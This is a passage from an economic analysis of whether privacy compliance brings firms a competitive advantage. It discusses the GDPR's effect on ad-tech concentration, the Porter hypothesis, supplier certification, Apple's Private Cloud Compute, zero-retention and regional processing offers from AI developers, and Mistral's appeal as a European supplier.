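Neither study can fully isolate the GDPR's effect, because the law reached so many websites that few unaffected ones were left for comparison. But three quarters of the first week's drop happened within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause with that timing.

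Google gained the most market share, but that doesn't show that it protected privacy better. Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so cautious owners drop suppliers they can't assess, and small, unfamiliar ones are the hardest to assess. Owners may also have kept Google because its advertising earned them more. Google was also among the first companies that a regulator punished in this market. Johnson and colleagues note that France's data protection authority fined it €100 million in December 2020 and €150 million in January 2022 over its cookie practices.

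Johnson and colleagues' results only partly support Campbell and colleagues' explanation. The rise in concentration didn't depend on whether sites asked visitors for consent, so it came from site owners' choices rather than visitors'. A one-off burden per supplier could still explain the rise if it falls on the site owner, who would have to check each supplier's compliance.

Some firms earned money because other firms had to comply. The consent manager Consensu and the security companies Cloudflare and DigiCert were among the five suppliers whose market share grew most in Peukert and colleagues' data.

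### Being ready first

A firm that is ready when a rule takes effect can keep selling while its rivals redesign their products. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, go further, arguing that a strict, well-designed pollution rule can push firms into innovations that recover some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more. They add that firms that face such a rule first can gain a lead over foreign competitors.

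One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that was facing closure for breaking its discharge permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purifies and reuses its plating water. A conventional treatment plant that only met the existing rules would have cost about $500,000. The new system saved more than $115,000 a year, and the cleaner water improved the plating.

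Economists objected that a firm wouldn't need a law to do something profitable. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited attention and incomplete information, and that a rule can draw their attention to waste they had overlooked. Their evidence is mainly case studies, which tend to feature successes. Palmer, Oates and Portney looked at national totals instead. American spending on pollution control came to $102 billion in 1992, while offsetting savings were less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* Almost two decades later, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The porter hypothesis at 20*, still found conflicting evidence.

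Economists now separate the claim into versions, a distinction that Lanoie and Ambec credit to Jaffe and Palmer in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*. The weak version is that regulation stimulates some innovation, as the GDPR did by creating a market for compliance software. The strong version is that the innovation more than pays for compliance, and the fall in technology firms' profits after the GDPR is evidence against it.

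The comparison with pollution also has limits. Pollution is often wasted raw material, so reducing it saves money. Keeping an old CV on a server costs almost nothing, so deleting it saves the vendor little unless there is a data breach.

Porter and van der Linde acknowledge that complying early helps a firm only if other countries adopt similar rules. American law made firms develop expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites, but that expertise is of little use abroad if no other country requires the work. A vendor that prepared for Colorado's 2024 act had a similar problem when the state replaced it. The GDPR also gives European firms less of a head start than a national pollution rule gives a factory, because the GDPR binds foreign firms that target customers in Europe.

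Websites that prepared early for the GDPR seem to have gained little. Cutting suppliers early meant giving up income, because advertising prices fall by about half when advertisers can't recognise the visitor, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite. Most sites waited until the last days, and regulators issued no fines in this market until the end of 2020. An early start gives a firm an advantage if regulators enforce the rule soon after it begins, or if customers refuse to buy from latecomers.

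### Putting data in order

The records that a firm organises to comply with the GDPR can also help it answer customers faster or find data for a new product. For example, the ranking vendor's engineers could use its applicant records to find the cause of a bad score.

This advantage lasts only until rivals organise their data too, which the same law requires of them. The advantage also depends on having the right to use the data. A vendor may know which employer supplied each CV and still have no legal basis for training on the CVs.

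The best evidence is Cao and Kretschmer's study of AI at only 11 American financial companies. In Cisco's 2026 survey, 96% of privacy staff said that good data controls had helped their firm be agile and innovate. Almost all respondents agreed with nearly every benefit listed, so the figure is little help in identifying which firms gained.

### Business buyers who require proof

Consumers rarely check how a service handles their data, but many business buyers have to. The GDPR requires the Munich employer to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, so its lawyers will ask the vendor for contract terms, security reports and a list of subcontractors. A vendor with these documents ready can close a sale sooner than a competitor that still has to write them.

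A certificate can shorten the process further. Suppose that checking a new vendor costs an employer €5,000 in staff time, or €1,000 if the vendor holds a certificate the employer trusts. The certificate saves each new customer €4,000, and the vendor can use that saving to win sales or charge for part of it. If the certificate costs €30,000 a year, it pays for itself with eight new customers a year, but only if the vendor can charge for the whole saving.

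Certification could also reduce the advantage of size. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that letting buyers rely on certified suppliers in low-risk cases would reduce the checks they must make and might make them less reluctant to use small suppliers. The GDPR already provides for certification, but a certificate does not relieve the buyer or the supplier of legal responsibility, so a careful buyer will still do some checks. Once every supplier has a certificate, having one is necessary to compete but no longer sets a supplier apart. Certification is therefore most valuable to suppliers that can afford it when others can't, which again favours larger firms.

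In Cisco's survey, 96% of respondents said external privacy certificates play an important role in choosing suppliers, but only 55% said their organisation requires AI suppliers to accept clear contract terms on data ownership and responsibility. If buyers cared as much about proof of privacy compliance as the first figure suggests, more of them would presumably require those terms too.

The same survey is the usual source for the claim that privacy spending speeds up sales. In it, 95% of respondents said the spending had reduced delays caused by customers' privacy concerns, but only 49% said their firm uses the effect on sales to measure the value of that spending. At least 46% therefore reported shorter delays without using this measure. The figures are self-reported and include no comparison with firms that spent less.

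### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A firm can also stand out by doing more than the law requires, if customers can verify it. Apple tried this with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. When a request to Apple Intelligence is too demanding for the phone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple promises that the servers use the data only to answer the request and delete it afterwards, and that nobody, including Apple's staff, can read it.

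The phone enforces part of this promise. Before sending anything, it requests a signed record of the server's software. It encrypts the user's request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and nobody can remove entries from that log without detection. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, gives them a virtual copy of the system to test on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. This is much stronger than a privacy policy, though outsiders still have to trust Apple's chips. Ordinary users also rely on researchers to do the checks. The promise doesn't cover requests that a user chooses to pass on to ChatGPT.

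Apple charges nothing extra for the service, but it needs a recent device, so customers pay through the price of the phone. The private design's effect on capability is harder to judge. Apple can't read requests to find out why an answer went wrong, or train on them. Its assistant fell behind its rivals' assistants, and in March 2025 Apple postponed a more personal version of Siri. But in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, and said that Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. If so, the private design can accommodate a better model, and Apple's lag probably had other causes.

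No published figure shows that Apple's privacy design has sold any phones. The closest evidence is a remark in January 2025 by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that iPhone 16 sales had done better against the previous year's in markets with Apple Intelligence than in those without it. The markets without it included China, where Apple's revenue fell by 11% that quarter while local phone makers were competing hard. The comparison is also between markets with and without the AI features, so it can't show what customers thought of the privacy design.

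Rivals also copied the idea quickly, so Apple's lead in offering this kind of protection lasted less than a year and a half. Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced its Private AI Compute in November 2025.

### Zero retention and regional processing

Developers that sell AI models to businesses make simpler promises. OpenAI normally keeps the requests and answers that pass through its programming interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't store them after replying. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement. In February 2025 OpenAI also began letting business customers keep their data in Europe. The GDPR doesn't generally require either promise, but both help customers comply.

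Customers can read the contract and the auditors' reports, but they can't directly check that OpenAI deletes their data. The *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit was an unusual test. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep doing so until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had none of their data to preserve. For consumers, the order overrode OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

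Zero retention doesn't work with services that rely on stored data, such as file storage and large overnight batches. It also has exceptions. For example, OpenAI may keep an image for review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material.

In February 2026 Anthropic began charging 10% more to keep processing for its newest model in the US, and OpenAI set the same surcharge for regional processing a month later. These are prices businesses actually pay, unlike the amounts people name in choice experiments. If the ranking vendor spent $2,000 a month on a model, regional processing would cost it another $200. Revenue from a single German customer who insisted on regional processing could cover that.

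Neither company publishes how many customers pay the surcharge or would have gone elsewhere without the option. Some of those customers choose the option to comply with a law or contract and have no particular preference for privacy. Because both companies offer nearly the same terms, the terms probably help each keep cautious customers without giving either an advantage over the other.

### Mistral and control over data

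Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023, promotes control over data as one of its main selling points. Businesses can run Mistral's models on their own machines or in a cloud of their choice. Mistral is also building data centres in France, so that customers can buy computing as well as models from a European company. American providers can store data in Europe, but they remain under American jurisdiction. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement.

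Among these cases, a customer that runs a Mistral model on its own servers can best check that its data stays private. It can disconnect the servers from the internet, and then no data can reach Mistral or anyone else. People who use Mistral's online assistant, Le Chat, have only the company's word. Mistral has also trained on the conversations of Le Chat's free users unless they opted out, much like its American competitors. It has an office in California too, so American courts may have some power over its hosted service.

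Customers who run Mistral's models privately must pay for hardware and maintenance staff, and the models have generally scored below the best American ones. When Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, it said customers would need at least four specialised processors to run it themselves. Other developers, including Chinese and American ones, also publish models that anyone can run on the same machines. Mistral's distinctive offer is therefore private deployment with support from a European supplier.

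Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Anthropic, which is American and doesn't let customers run its models on their own servers, also grew, from about $1 billion to $14 billion over roughly the same period. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, and a company that starts small can multiply its sales more easily.

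Mistral's largest deals also had several motives. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became a customer at the same time as it invested €1.3 billion in the company in September 2025. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026, and a defence ministry has reasons other than privacy law to prefer a domestic supplier. Data control probably helped to win both deals, but the public record doesn't show how much. American rivals could match Mistral's contract terms and server locations within months, but they can't become European companies, so Mistral's appeal as a European supplier should last longer than Apple's lead did.
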